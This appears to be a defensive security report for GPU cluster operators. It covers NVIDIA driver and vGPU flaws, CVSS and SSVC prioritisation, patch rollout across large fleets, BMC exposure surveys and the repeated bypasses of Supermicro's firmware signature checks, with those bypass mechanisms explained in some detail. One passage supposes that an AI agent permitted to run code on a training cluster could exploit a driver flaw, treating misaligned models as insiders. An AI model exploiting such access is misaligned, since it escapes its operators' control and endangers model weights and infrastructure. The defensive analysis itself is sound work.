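The reader should first check whether the advisory lists a fixed version for their driver branch. A branch that isn't listed may still be vulnerable, as R575 probably was in May. The same may have been true of the 615 branch in December. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) includes 615.71.09 among the Linux drivers that fixed a large group of flaws in September. On December 7, NVIDIA disclosed another Linux driver flaw, CVE-2026-65152. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, lists fixed versions 580.196.11,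 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, but none for the 615 branch. An owner who moved to that branch in the fall probably has to change branches again.

The next thing to check is the fixed version, which NVIDIA expresses in two ways. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24187 lists the affected R595 drivers as those "prior to 595.71.05", so 595.71.05 is safe. For vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, the record lists versions "prior to and including vGPU 20.0", so 20.0 is vulnerable and the owner needs a later release. The flaw affects both the vGPU manager on the host and the driver in each virtual machine, so a cloud provider that updates the manager still needs its tenants to update their drivers.

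Owners should take driver version numbers from NVIDIA, not from news reports or vulnerability databases, which sometimes get them wrong. TechRadar told Linux users to install 590.48.01, which is older than the first safe R595 driver. For the Windows driver in the same NVIDIA bulletin, secualive.jp's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026) gives 595.36 as the first safe version, while Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives 596.36.

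The attack route is harder to determine. "Local" means the attacker needs an account or a running program on the machine, which every customer of a shared GPU server has. For CVE-2026-24187, NVIDIA adds only that an attacker could cause a "use-after-free", in which the driver keeps using memory it has already released. A cloud provider would also want to know whether a program in a container can trigger the flaw, because containers keep programs apart but share the host's operating system and driver. NVIDIA's description of the December flaw is better. According to Schock, an attacker without administrator rights needs access to the GPU's device interfaces and can then change read-only memory shared with the host. Programs that use the GPU usually have this access, so the provider can tell that its customers are potential attackers.

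Owners should follow the bulletins as well as CVE records. Vulners dates the May bulletin to May 19, but the CVE record came out on May 26. A scanner that depended on the record would have missed the flaw for a week.

### Calculating a CVSS score

NVIDIA uses version 3.1 of CVSS. Its *base score* combines eight judgments about a flaw. Five of them have these numerical weights:

| Judgment | Weights |
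|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |

The other three are the effects on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which mean secrecy, correctness and whether the system keeps working. Each counts 0.56 for a high effect, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

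ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the score is zero too.

CVE-2026-24190, also from the May bulletin, affects both the Windows and Linux drivers. It lets a user access GPU resources that should be off limits. The attack is local and simple, and it requires low privileges and no action by anyone else. The scope is unchanged, and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

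1. ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83
4. Base score = 5.87 + 1.83 = 7.70 from these rounded figures, or 7.708 without rounding, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8

The two parts match the 5.9 and 1.8 in a copy of MITRE's record. Ordinary rounding would have given 7.7, but CVSS always rounds up.

The scope is *changed* when an attack on one component harms something that a different authority controls. The standard example is a program in a virtual machine that takes over the host. In that case, low privileges count 0.68 and high privileges 0.5, and two lines of the formula are different:

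Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), rounded up, with a maximum of 10

CVE-2026-24187 has the same values as CVE-2026-24190 except that its scope is rated "changed". The impact is then 6.05 and the exploitability 2.01, which gives 8.70 and rounds up to 8.8. The judgment about scope therefore raises the score by a full point.

Such judgments are often debatable. HardverFokusz.hu gives a score of 9.9 to CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the vGPU manager that NVIDIA fixed in September. vuln.today, which publishes automated vulnerability analyses, gives it 7.8, with the same values as CVE-2026-24190. Changing the scope would raise that to 8.8, and also treating the attack as coming over a network would raise it to 9.9. A changed scope is easy to justify because the manager runs on the host and serves customers' virtual machines, but the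 case for a network attack is less obvious.

A score can also be too low. CVE-2026-47496 lets an ordinary user in a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory, and vuln.today scores it 7.3. That score is based on an unchanged scope, but this seems to be a clear case of changed scope, which would raise the score to 8.7.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026) compares NIST's CVSS values with NVIDIA's for 40 flaws, with eight values per flaw. NIST and NVIDIA agree on 248 of the 320 values, or 77.5%. When NIST disagreed, it often chose a more severe value because NVIDIA had published too little information. For CVE-2026-24142, they agree on only two of the eight values, and the score is 6.3 with NVIDIA's values and 9.8 with NIST's. NIST also makes mistakes, such as marking one local flaw as requiring another user's action while explaining that the attacker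 doesn't need it.

A difference of a few tenths between two flaws' scores is therefore meaningless. Owners should read the eight values, which take up one line in the bulletin, and correct any that don't fit their system.

### What the score leaves out

The base score doesn't account for who can reach a particular machine. CVE-2026-65162, in NVIDIA's AIStore storage software, has the maximum score of 10.0, but according to vuln.today, attackers can exploit it only if an old data-processing feature is switched on and reachable over the network. The flaw poses little risk to an owner who has switched that feature off.

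The score also doesn't reflect what the machine holds. The driver flaw gets the same 8.8 on a test server with public data as on a server with the weights of an unreleased model. CVSS has optional *environmental* values that let an owner adjust the score for the machine's exposure and importance. They are worth using for the most valuable machines, but filling them in for every flaw on every cluster would take a lot of time.

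The third omission is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The best-known source for this is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and owners have a clear remedy. A flaw in the catalog deserves urgent attention, but attackers may also be using flaws that aren't in it, because somebody has to notice the attack, identify the flaw and tell CISA before it is listed.

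Another source is EPSS, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Vulners lists a score of 0.0002 for the May bulletin, or two chances in 10,000. This suggests that mass attacks are unlikely, but the score is less useful to a company that expects a skilled attacker to target it specifically, because EPSS is based on attacks that defenders have observed.

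### The attack on NHN Cloud

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into its systems. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), which summarizes a BleepingComputer report, the attackers broke into containers in the company's Gwangju region, installed malware and compromised a hypervisor, the layer that keeps customers' machines apart. NHN found traces of outside communication involving some customers' machines on that hypervisor. It hasn't confirmed that any personal data was stolen.

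Cloud providers therefore face real attacks through GPU flaws, not just laboratory demonstrations. Attackers had already exploited GPU driver flaws on phones, including flaws in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. But the evidence in this case comes from NHN, which has some reason to blame a supplier and hasn't disclosed which flaws the attackers used. CISA has no CVE number to add to its list until somebody identifies them.

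NHN recorded the first break-in attempt on November 29, 60 days after NVIDIA's September bulletin. ThreatRoundup names five flaws from that bulletin, including CVE-2026-47496, the one with the doubtful 7.3 score, but says nobody knows whether the attackers used any of them. If they did, NHN had about two months to install the patch, but patching wouldn't have helped if they used a flaw that NVIDIA hadn't yet fixed. NVIDIA published CVE-2026-65152 the day after NHN's announcement. No public evidence connects that flaw to the attack, though an attacker in a container could plausibly use a flaw of that kind to reach the host.

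There is too little evidence to give a typical time between a GPU patch and the first attack. In the AMI case, CISA confirmed attacks 106 days after the patch, but they may have started much earlier. For other kinds of product, attacks sometimes begin before a patch is available. Around the start of October 2026, a headline published alongside Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) said that FortiMail, an email security product, was under attack while its maker was still preparing a fix. Owners shouldn't count on a safe period after a bulletin.

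### Choosing an action with SSVC

SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to an action. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with CISA. CISA's version asks:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working attack?
2. Could an attacker reliably automate the attack against many targets?
3. Would a successful attack give total or only partial control of the component?
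4. How much would the attack harm the organization's essential work and the public?

There are four possible results. *Track* means installing the patch on the normal schedule. *Track\** means doing the same while watching for changes. *Attend* means patching sooner than normal, and *Act* means patching as soon as possible.

CISA answers the first three questions in many CVE records and leaves the last to the owner. For CVE-2026-24187, it found that nobody was exploiting the flaw, that attackers could not automate an attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control. If the owner decides that a successful attack would do great harm, the result is Track\*. If somebody started exploiting the flaw, the result would change to Act, but the CVSS score would stay at 8.8.

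The main advantage of SSVC is that the owner knows in advance which news would change the plan. But the answers can go out of date. CISA's answers for this flaw are from May 26, the day the CVE record came out, so "no exploitation" is weak evidence about December. After the attack on NHN, a cautious cloud provider would treat any serious driver flaw that its customers can trigger as if somebody were already exploiting it.

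CISA's answers for similar flaws are a rough guide to how its method would rank the two most severe flaws of September 2026, one in the vGPU manager (scored 9.9) and the other the login credentials written into NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (9.8). CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24200 (GCVE-0-2026-24200)* (2026) lists the same three answers for an earlier vGPU manager flaw as CISA gave for the Linux driver flaw. *CVE-2025-33222* (2025), a database entry on login credentials written into another NVIDIA product, lists no exploitation, but says that an attack could be automated and would give total control. That combination leads to Attend when the potential harm is great. CISA's method would therefore probably put the Infrastructure Controller flaw ahead of the vGPU manager flaw, despite its slightly lower score.

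That order makes sense for a national agency worried about attacks on many organizations at once, but less so for a cloud provider mainly worried about its own customers. Another version of SSVC, for organizations that install patches, also factors in how exposed the system is, so it suits a cloud provider better.

### Ranking four flaws for two clusters

Suppose a shared GPU cloud and an isolated training cluster both have four unpatched flaws in the products they use. The cloud rents out virtual machines that share GPUs through vGPU. The training cluster belongs to one AI developer, has no internet connection and doesn't use vGPU. Both have B300 servers and manage their machines with NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, on a management network that ordinary users can't reach.

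| Flaw | Score | Shared GPU cloud | Isolated training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU manager, CVE-2026-47574 | 9.9 | First: any customer could try it and might reach other customers' data | Nothing to fix |
| Credentials in Infrastructure Controller, CVE-2026-65113 | 9.8 | Second: controls many servers, but customers can't reach it | First: one intruder on the management network could control many servers |
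| Linux driver, CVE-2026-24187 | 8.8 | Third: mostly inside each customer's virtual machine | Second: staff and their programs can reach it on machines that hold model weights |
| B300 controller, CVE-2025-33242 | Medium | Fourth: next maintenance | Third: next break in training |

NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the setup and management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that versions up to 1.9 contain built-in credentials. These may be the same in every copy, so anyone who extracts them from one copy could try them on others. Version 2.0 fixes this and 13 other flaws, including one where an important function requires no login. On the day they read the bulletin, both owners should check who can reach the controller, because restricting access is quick and the upgrade may take longer. If the cloud's customers can reach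 the controller, securing it becomes the cloud's first priority.

A cloud that rents out containers instead of virtual machines should fix the driver flaw first, because all the customers on a server use the host's driver. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly advises research-computing centers to install the May drivers first on shared GPU systems, machines with many users and machines that run untrusted programs.

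Isolation changes the training cluster's priorities less than its owner might expect, because employees and malicious files can still get past it. An AI agent that the developer allows to run code on these machines could also exploit the driver flaw, since an ordinary account would give it the low privileges the attack requires. The draft SL5 standard treats misaligned models as a kind of insider.

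The B300 flaw comes last in both clusters. VPNCentral's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM in March* describes it as a way to "modify unsupported registries" in a small controller, which could stop the server working or corrupt data. Corrupted data would be serious in a training run, but the flaw is rated medium and has no known attacks, so it doesn't justify stopping a run. The bulletin lists versions up to 1.0 as affected and 1.4 as fixed. The status of versions in between is unclear, so an owner running any version before 1.4 should install 1.4.

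If the developer starts using vGPU to divide some GPUs among its researchers, the vGPU manager flaw, previously irrelevant, immediately becomes urgent. The owner should therefore repeat the ranking whenever the cluster's use changes, even if no new bulletins have come out.

### From 14 flaws to 114

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU drivers and vGPU software, eight times as many as in May. HardverFokusz.hu counts 98 in the drivers and 16 in vGPU. According to Security NEXT, the driver flaws affect components such as firmware and the kernel-mode part of the driver, which has wide control over the machine. Security NEXT lists 63 of the 98 as high severity and 35 as medium. Subtracting these from HardverFokusz.hu's totals for each severity level leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium flaws in vGPU.

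The increase extends beyond drivers. stack.watch, which counts published vulnerabilities, lists 418 for NVIDIA in 2026 up to November 17, compared with 174 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024. The 2024 figure is too low, because NVIDIA's acknowledgments for that year cover at least 37 flaws. Part of the increase comes from NVIDIA having more software to report on. Its November records include eight flaws in Slurm, a widely used program for scheduling work on clusters, and many in OpenShell, which runs programs in isolated environments.

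The average score rose from 6.74 in 2025 to 7.33 in 2026, so the additional flaws aren't mostly trivial. But a different mix of products could also raise the average, since flaws attackers can reach over a network tend to score higher than local driver flaws.

Owners have less work than the number of flaws suggests, because one new driver fixes all the September flaws in that driver, and normally the May flaws too. An owner therefore needs to rank updates, not 114 separate flaws, and can usually judge an update by its most dangerous flaw. The number of bulletins is a better measure of the workload, and stack.watch lists ten between October 27 and November 17, almost all for AI software such as TensorRT and Megatron-LM. An owner can skip bulletins for products it doesn't use, but only if it has a reliable list of what it runs.

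The large September bulletin also makes selective patching less attractive. A cloud provider that skips the update has to judge correctly that none of the 98 driver flaws is dangerous on its systems. Installing the updated driver is probably safer and may take less time than studying each flaw.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

AI can find serious firmware flaws. Google's and Anthropic's models independently found the flaw in EDK II that people had missed for 18 years. It is much less clear how many of NVIDIA's 2026 flaws AI found.

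NVIDIA's acknowledgments for 2025 and 2026 name two automated tools. The Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine shares credit for CVE-2025-33250 with researchers at Tencent, and NVIDIA thanks "Wiz AI Dast Agent" without linking it to a particular flaw. Only one of several hundred numbered flaws is therefore credited to an automated tool. Most credits name only people, such as Yegor Vasilenko for CVE-2026-24187, and Sihyun Roh and Byoungyoung Lee of Seoul National University for CVE-2026-24190. Any of these people could have used AI without the credits showing it, so one is the minimum number of flaws found with such tools. A credit to a team called "AI Red Team" doesn't show that AI was used either, because the team may test AI products without using AI to find the flaws.

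Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected companies access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software, and named NVIDIA as a partner. The jump from 14 flaws to 114 within months of the launch would fit with the model having found them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. NVIDIA might have been clearing a backlog or searching harder with older methods. The acknowledgments that NVIDIA published before the September bulletin don't mention Anthropic, but they may not cover flaws that NVIDIA's own staff found with Anthropic's model. They list 14 flaws for NVIDIA's offensive security team in 2025 and none in 2026, so they probably leave out much of the company's internal work.

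CVE records don't settle the question either. The format lets a vendor credit a tool as well as a person. NVIDIA names the finder of CVE-2026-24187 in its acknowledgments, but its CVE record credits nobody.

AI could also give owners less time to install a patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of software to find what a patch changed. This was possible with AMI's firmware, and it is particularly easy with NVIDIA's Linux driver because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules. A model that can find an unknown flaw should be able to make this comparison quickly, but it isn't publicly known whether the attackers at NHN, or any others, have used AI this way on a GPU driver. If strangers or AI agents run code on a machine, its owner should install fixes for serious driver flaws within days, without waiting for CISA to confirm an attack.

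## Installing updates across a GPU cluster and confirming that they worked

Installing a fix within days is hard when it has to go onto more than a thousand busy servers. Each server must stop its work, restart and pass a test before anyone can use it again, and a faulty fix could disable all of them at once. A fix can also install correctly and still leave the flaw in place. Owners of some Supermicro servers installed a fix in early 2025 and needed two more for the same flaw over the next year.

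### The rollout, step by step

NIST counts verification as part of patching, along with identifying, prioritizing, obtaining and installing updates, as *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) notes. On a GPU cluster the work usually has ten steps:

1. List every server with the current version of its driver and of each piece of firmware. Compare the list with purchase records, because a server whose BMC has dropped off the network won't appear in an automatic scan.
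2. Check that the new versions work together. A GPU driver supports only certain firmware, and the AI software needs particular versions of the libraries that come with the driver.
3. Prepare a way back. Keep the old files and a record of the settings, and find out whether each device will accept its old version again.
4. Update a small test group that includes every hardware model in the cluster, and run real work on it for at least a day.
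5. Drain the first wave of servers. The scheduler, which is the program that assigns jobs, stops sending them new work, and current jobs finish or stop at a convenient point.
6. Save the state of any training job, including the weights, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data. Confirm that the saved copy loads before stopping the job.
7. Install the updates in the order that the server maker specifies. The BMC often comes first, because other firmware updates pass through it.
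8. Restart whatever the update requires, and check that the new version is running and not just stored.
9. Test the server's health. All eight GPUs should be present, the links between them should run at full speed, and a short calculation should give the known answer in the usual time.
10. Return the wave to service, watch it for a few hours, and start the next. Agree beforehand on a number of failures that will stop the rollout.

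The health test should include the BMC's network settings. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that many servers have a network port that the BMC and the host share. If the BMC's configuration resets, the BMC can pick up a new address on whatever network that port is plugged into. An update that fixes a flaw but wipes the settings could therefore expose the BMC to outsiders.

An attacker could also reinstall the old version until the device's version counter blocks it. If the owner controls the minimum version, it makes sense to raise it only after the last wave has run normally for a few days. If the device raises it automatically, the owner can't reinstall the old version, so the test group should run for longer before the first wave starts.

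### Restarts and isolated networks

The server maker's release notes have the final word on restarts, but this is the usual pattern:

| Update | What has to restart | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | The BMC | Remote control, briefly; the host normally keeps working |
| Start-up firmware, including processor microcode | The host | Everything on the server |
| GPU tray firmware | Often the whole server, with a full power cycle | Everything on the server |
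| GPU driver and the GSP firmware inside it | The driver; many owners restart the host to be safe | All GPU work |
| Network card | The card or the host | The server's network traffic |
| Network switch | The switch | Traffic for every server that depends on it |

A full power cycle requires cutting the server's electricity supply, because standby power keeps the BMC running after the operating system shuts down. Restarting only the BMC is much quicker. HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, found that a reset took 45 to 90 seconds in tests on an HPE controller.

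Servers on an isolated network can't download updates, so a staff member downloads the files on a connected machine, checks the vendor's signatures, and compares each file's hash with the one the vendor publishes. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recommends this comparison for BMC firmware on any network. Staff then transfer the files over a one-way link or on a disk used for nothing else, and a second person repeats the comparison on the isolated network. Staff also have to transfer data that connected clusters fetch automatically, such as new reference values for attestation and lists of revoked certificates. Without this data, correctly updated servers might fail their checks.

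### What it costs to update 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and each update takes a server out of service for 40 minutes. The owner updates the servers in 20 waves of about 63. These figures are illustrative.

GPU time lost = 10,000 × 40 ÷ 60 = about 6,700 GPU-hours

Length of the rollout = 20 × 40 minutes = 13 hours 20 minutes

The lost time is worth about $20,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Around 95% of the cluster keeps working throughout, so this method suits a company that answers users' requests or runs many separate jobs.

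A large training run is different because its GPUs exchange results after every step. If one server leaves, the whole run stops. Suppose the run uses the whole cluster and takes 15 minutes to reload its saved state and get going again:

| Method | GPU-hours lost | Value at $3 | Time the run is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, 20 waves | 6,700 | $20,000 | No shared run |
| One run, all servers updated at once | 9,200 | $27,500 | 55 minutes |
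| One run that leaves 63 servers spare, 19 swaps | 45,000 | $135,000 | 4 hours 45 minutes in total |
| One run, stopped for all 20 waves | 136,000 | $407,500 | 13 hours 35 minutes |

In the third method, the owner updates the 63 spare servers, swaps them with 63 servers from the run, and repeats until every server is updated. Each swap stops the other 1,187 servers for 15 minutes. The table doesn't include the cost of keeping 63 servers spare for the rest of the year.

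Updating everything in one stop is therefore by far the cheapest method for a single run, but it loses the main advantage of waves, which is finding a problem before it affects many servers. If the update fails on 1% of servers, the first wave of 63 has a 47% chance of revealing the problem, rising to 85% over the first three waves, usually after only a few failures. With a single stop, the owner would have 12 or 13 broken servers at once and might be unable to resume the run. A sensible compromise is to test the update on spare servers for several days and then update the rest at the next planned break.

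The risk of a faulty update and the time engineers need to test it are better reasons to delay patching a serious flaw than the cost of GPU time. Even the most expensive method in the table costs much less than retraining a frontier model, so that cost rarely justifies a delay of weeks.

The 13-hour estimate also assumes that each server is idle when its turn comes. If jobs run for up to two days and the owner waits for all the jobs in one wave of servers to finish before starting on the next, 20 waves could take 40 days. Updating each server as soon as its current job ends would be much faster, but it requires software to track a thousand servers at different stages.

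### How long servers stay unpatched

*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes how one of the largest data-center operators updated the firmware on its network cards. When the operator relied on regular maintenance rounds, the update took more than 60 days to reach 90% of the fleet and more than 120 days to reach the last machines. New software that targeted servers without the update cut the whole rollout to less than four weeks.

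Installation is only part of the delay. When a bug silently corrupted memory on a network card that the operator had designed itself, its engineers took about two weeks to reproduce the fault, one to fix it and two to test the new firmware. They finished installing it about six weeks after a scheduled freeze on changes ended. Bugs in cards from outside vendors typically took around five months to resolve, and one took 52 weeks. Even the fastest of these fixes went through seven to ten weeks of testing by the vendor, the server's manufacturer and the operator. The people who made this comparison also built the in-house card, so they had a reason to make the card look good, but the long wait for vendors fits what happened with AMI's patch.

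Few companies can design their own network cards, but any owner can copy the main idea of the rollout software by looking for machines that the normal process has missed.

An average patch time hides those machines. If an owner patches 90 servers in 10 days and another 10 in 200 days, the average is 29 days, which describes neither group. The average also usually leaves out servers that never get the patch. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* warns about both problems and adds that organizations differ on when they consider a flaw closed. Owners should instead report the share of all affected servers that passed verification within 7, 30 and 90 days.

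Many organizations don't finish installing even their most urgent patches. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data covers 13,000 organizations and all kinds of software. The rate for firmware is probably lower, since updating it usually means stopping the machine.

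BMCs can go unpatched for years. In January 2022, Kopriva counted 22,120 of HPE's BMCs on the open internet (*Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet*, 2022). Many still lacked the fix for a 2017 flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8. Kopriva emailed incident response teams around the world, but about two weeks later the count had fallen by less than 3%.

Sometimes the server maker is responsible for delays in patching. SC Media reported that Eclypsium was still finding Pantsdown, a 2019 BMC flaw with a severity score of 9.8, on Quanta's servers three years later. NetApp had dealt with the flaw immediately. Cloudflare, which runs Quanta servers, described a better outcome for a BMC flaw in its own fleet. Quanta supplied new firmware, and Cloudflare's staff installed it and validated the fix.

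Some machines have no new firmware to install. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) tracked start-up firmware for about 10,000 fairly recent computer models, including laptops and servers, and found that a quarter had received no new version in two years. It also found at least one high-severity flaw in 98% of the firmware released in 2025. Matrosov and Pagani work for Binarly, which sells tools for finding such flaws, but they also reported that the average number of flaws per firmware image is falling.

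### What the August 2026 survey of BMCs found

Moore presented the largest recent survey of BMCs at two security conferences in August 2026. Moore's team scanned the public internet and a sample of runZero customers' networks. They also used AI models to search the firmware of 40 vendors for flaws, and confirmed 123. Kerner reported that these flaws were largely unpatched at the time, and that some of the exposed devices control servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

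| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the survey | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| An attacker could get in without a login, using flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gives strangers a password hash that they can try to crack | 18.6% | 47.4% |

Moore's DEF CON slides have slightly different figures, a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. Those figures include weak and default passwords, which may explain part of the difference.

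The jump from 2% to 23% came from new ways that Moore's team had found to break into the same machines, so it isn't evidence that owners became more careless. A BMC with every available patch could have looked safe in July and been easy to attack in August. The first figures, 2.0% and 8.3%, are better evidence of neglect.

BMCs on the internet are probably no safer than those inside companies, although they appear safer in the survey. About 22% of the devices that answered on the internet were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the total without testing them. Excluding the decoys, an attacker could enter about 29% of the devices without a login, much the same share as inside companies. The internal sample is also biased, because it covers only organizations that buy a network-scanning product.

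Some of the weaknesses have been public since 2013, when researchers published three flaws in IPMI, an old standard for controlling servers remotely. In Moore's scan of the public internet, 40,634 devices answered IPMI requests. Of these, 59% still gave out password hashes, 19% accepted a login with no user name, and 2% completed a session with no password. Owners can switch off the last two, but the IPMI standard requires the first, so no vendor can patch it without violating the standard. The owner's best remedy is to turn IPMI off.

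Firmware maintenance is uneven. Moore found 694 servers in 84 organizations whose HPE controllers still had their factory passwords. At least 26 ran version 2.40 of the firmware for iLO 4, an older HPE controller. The 2017 flaw that Kopriva described affects every iLO 4 version before 2.53, so those servers had gone about nine years without the fix. Another 269 ran HPE's last iLO 4 release. Their owners had installed every update or bought the machines late, but hadn't changed the password. Servers with factory passwords are probably worse maintained than most, so these shares don't apply to BMCs in general.

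Until a patch is available, owners can make BMCs much harder to reach. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends limiting access to trusted addresses or a dedicated management network. Moore's first two recommendations are to disable IPMI wherever possible and to disable the internal channel that lets the server's own operating system control the BMC without a password. Disabling that channel is particularly important for cloud providers that rent out whole machines, because a tenant who controls the operating system could otherwise rewrite the BMC's firmware.

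### Three attempts to fix one Supermicro flaw

In January 2025, Supermicro told customers about several BMC flaws that an NVIDIA researcher had found. One of them, CVE-2024-10237, let an attacker install altered firmware even though the BMC checked signatures. Supermicro released a fix that month, and an owner who installed it would have seen a new version number and a successful update.

The BMC didn't confirm that the table listing which parts of a firmware file were covered by the vendor's signature came from the vendor. It read the table from the uploaded file, computed a hash of the listed parts, and compared the result with the signature. An attacker could supply a new table that pointed to untouched copies of the original parts elsewhere in the file. The signature then matched, and the BMC installed and ran altered code that it had never checked.

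The first fix restricted what the table could list, but the uploaded file still supplied the table. Binarly found a way around the restriction in May 2025. It also found the same kind of mistake in a separate version of the checking code that Supermicro used on other boards. On those boards, the attack also defeated the BMC's root of trust. Binarly's chief executive, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*, called this evidence of how fragile such checks can be.

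| Flaws | Who found them | Fix | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | NVIDIA researcher | January 2025 | An attacker could still supply a false table |
| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly, May 2025 | September 2025 | The BMC checked the table's position but not whether it was genuine |
| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly, October 2025 | January 2026 | Old signing keys stayed valid; one board ran its new check in a less protected place |

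Supermicro's bulletin for the second round lists nearly 100 boards and modules for CVE-2025-6198. Judging by the model names, some of the boards are for GPU servers. The bulletin was easy to misread. For the X12STW-F board, it lists version 01.07.01 as the fix for one flaw and 01.07.03 as the fix for the other, so an owner who stopped at the first version would have fixed only one flaw. According to Ivanov, the second flaw was fixed in a still later version, 01.07.09. Supermicro was also still testing some products when it published the bulletin.

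On the X12STW-F, Supermicro's September fix added checks on where the table was but removed the January fix's restrictions on what it could list. Binarly got around the new checks on both kinds of board.

Binarly reported CVE-2025-12007 on October 16, 2025. Supermicro confirmed it eight days later and published it on January 17, 2026, 93 days after the report. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that the latest firmware at the time still accepted 01.03.47, a much older official version that had the original mistake. An attacker could have reinstalled that version and used the first and easiest form of the attack.

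Ivanov examined the January 2026 firmware and concluded that it finally solves the problem. The BMC now checks that the signature covers the table it uses. The new firmware also rejects older versions, but only because the new rules forbid their layout. Matrosov and Pagani warn that a later change could make downgrades possible again.

Supermicro could have removed that risk by changing its signing keys, but it kept the old ones. On one board, the X13SEM-F, it also moved the check from a protected environment to the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already has full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it. Ivanov found no clear reason for the move.

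Supermicro gave the second-round flaws a CVSS score of 7.2, mainly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC. It knew of no attacks using them. But an attacker could gain those rights through a separate Supermicro flaw, listed in Moore's DEF CON slides, that turns a low-privilege account into an administrator. An attacker might also persuade a real administrator to install a malicious file. The administrator could detect the change by comparing the file's hash with the one on Supermicro's website, even though the BMC would accept the file.

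Moore describes weak update checks at several unnamed vendors besides Supermicro, including one whose controllers read the signature-checking key from a file that an attacker could replace. *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2026) classified 358 BMC flaws from 2020 to 2025. About 90% were coding mistakes and about 9% were design problems such as weak update checks, but the design problems tended to be more severe. NVIDIA and AMI had more design problems than most other vendors, so owners of NVIDIA's own servers should test updates as carefully as Supermicro's customers.

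### Checking that a fix worked

At best, a version number proves that the new firmware is running, but the fix may be incomplete. Owners can get better evidence in four ways.

The most useful check is an independent retest. The tester should try variations on the original attack, because Supermicro's first two fixes blocked the exact attacks that prompted them but not variations. Whoever found the flaw is usually the best tester, and a buyer can ask the vendor whether that person tested the fix before release. For the third round, Binarly published the files that demonstrate its attacks, so a large owner could try them on a spare server of the same model. If the server rejects them, the fix blocks those versions of the attack, but others may still work. Smaller owners can look for a published retest and treat a first fix to signature checks as provisional until there is one.

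Owners can test the second protection, refusal of old firmware, without special skills. After updating a spare server, they try to reinstall the last official version that had the flaw. If the server accepts it, an attacker with administrator rights could also reinstall it. This is a realistic danger, since Moore lists forced downgrades as a normal step in taking over a BMC. Owners should report a successful downgrade to the vendor and ask when the device will enforce a minimum version.

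Revoking the old signing key is a stronger protection, and only the vendor can do it. The device stops trusting the key, so it rejects every file signed with it, including all the flawed versions. This is essential if someone has stolen the key. It is more debatable for an ordinary flaw, because a reliable minimum version gives the same protection, and a mistake while changing keys could leave servers unable to accept any update. Supermicro's firmware seems to have had no dedicated minimum-version check, so the case for new keys was strong. Buyers should ask whether a vendor revokes the key or raises the minimum version after a serious flaw.

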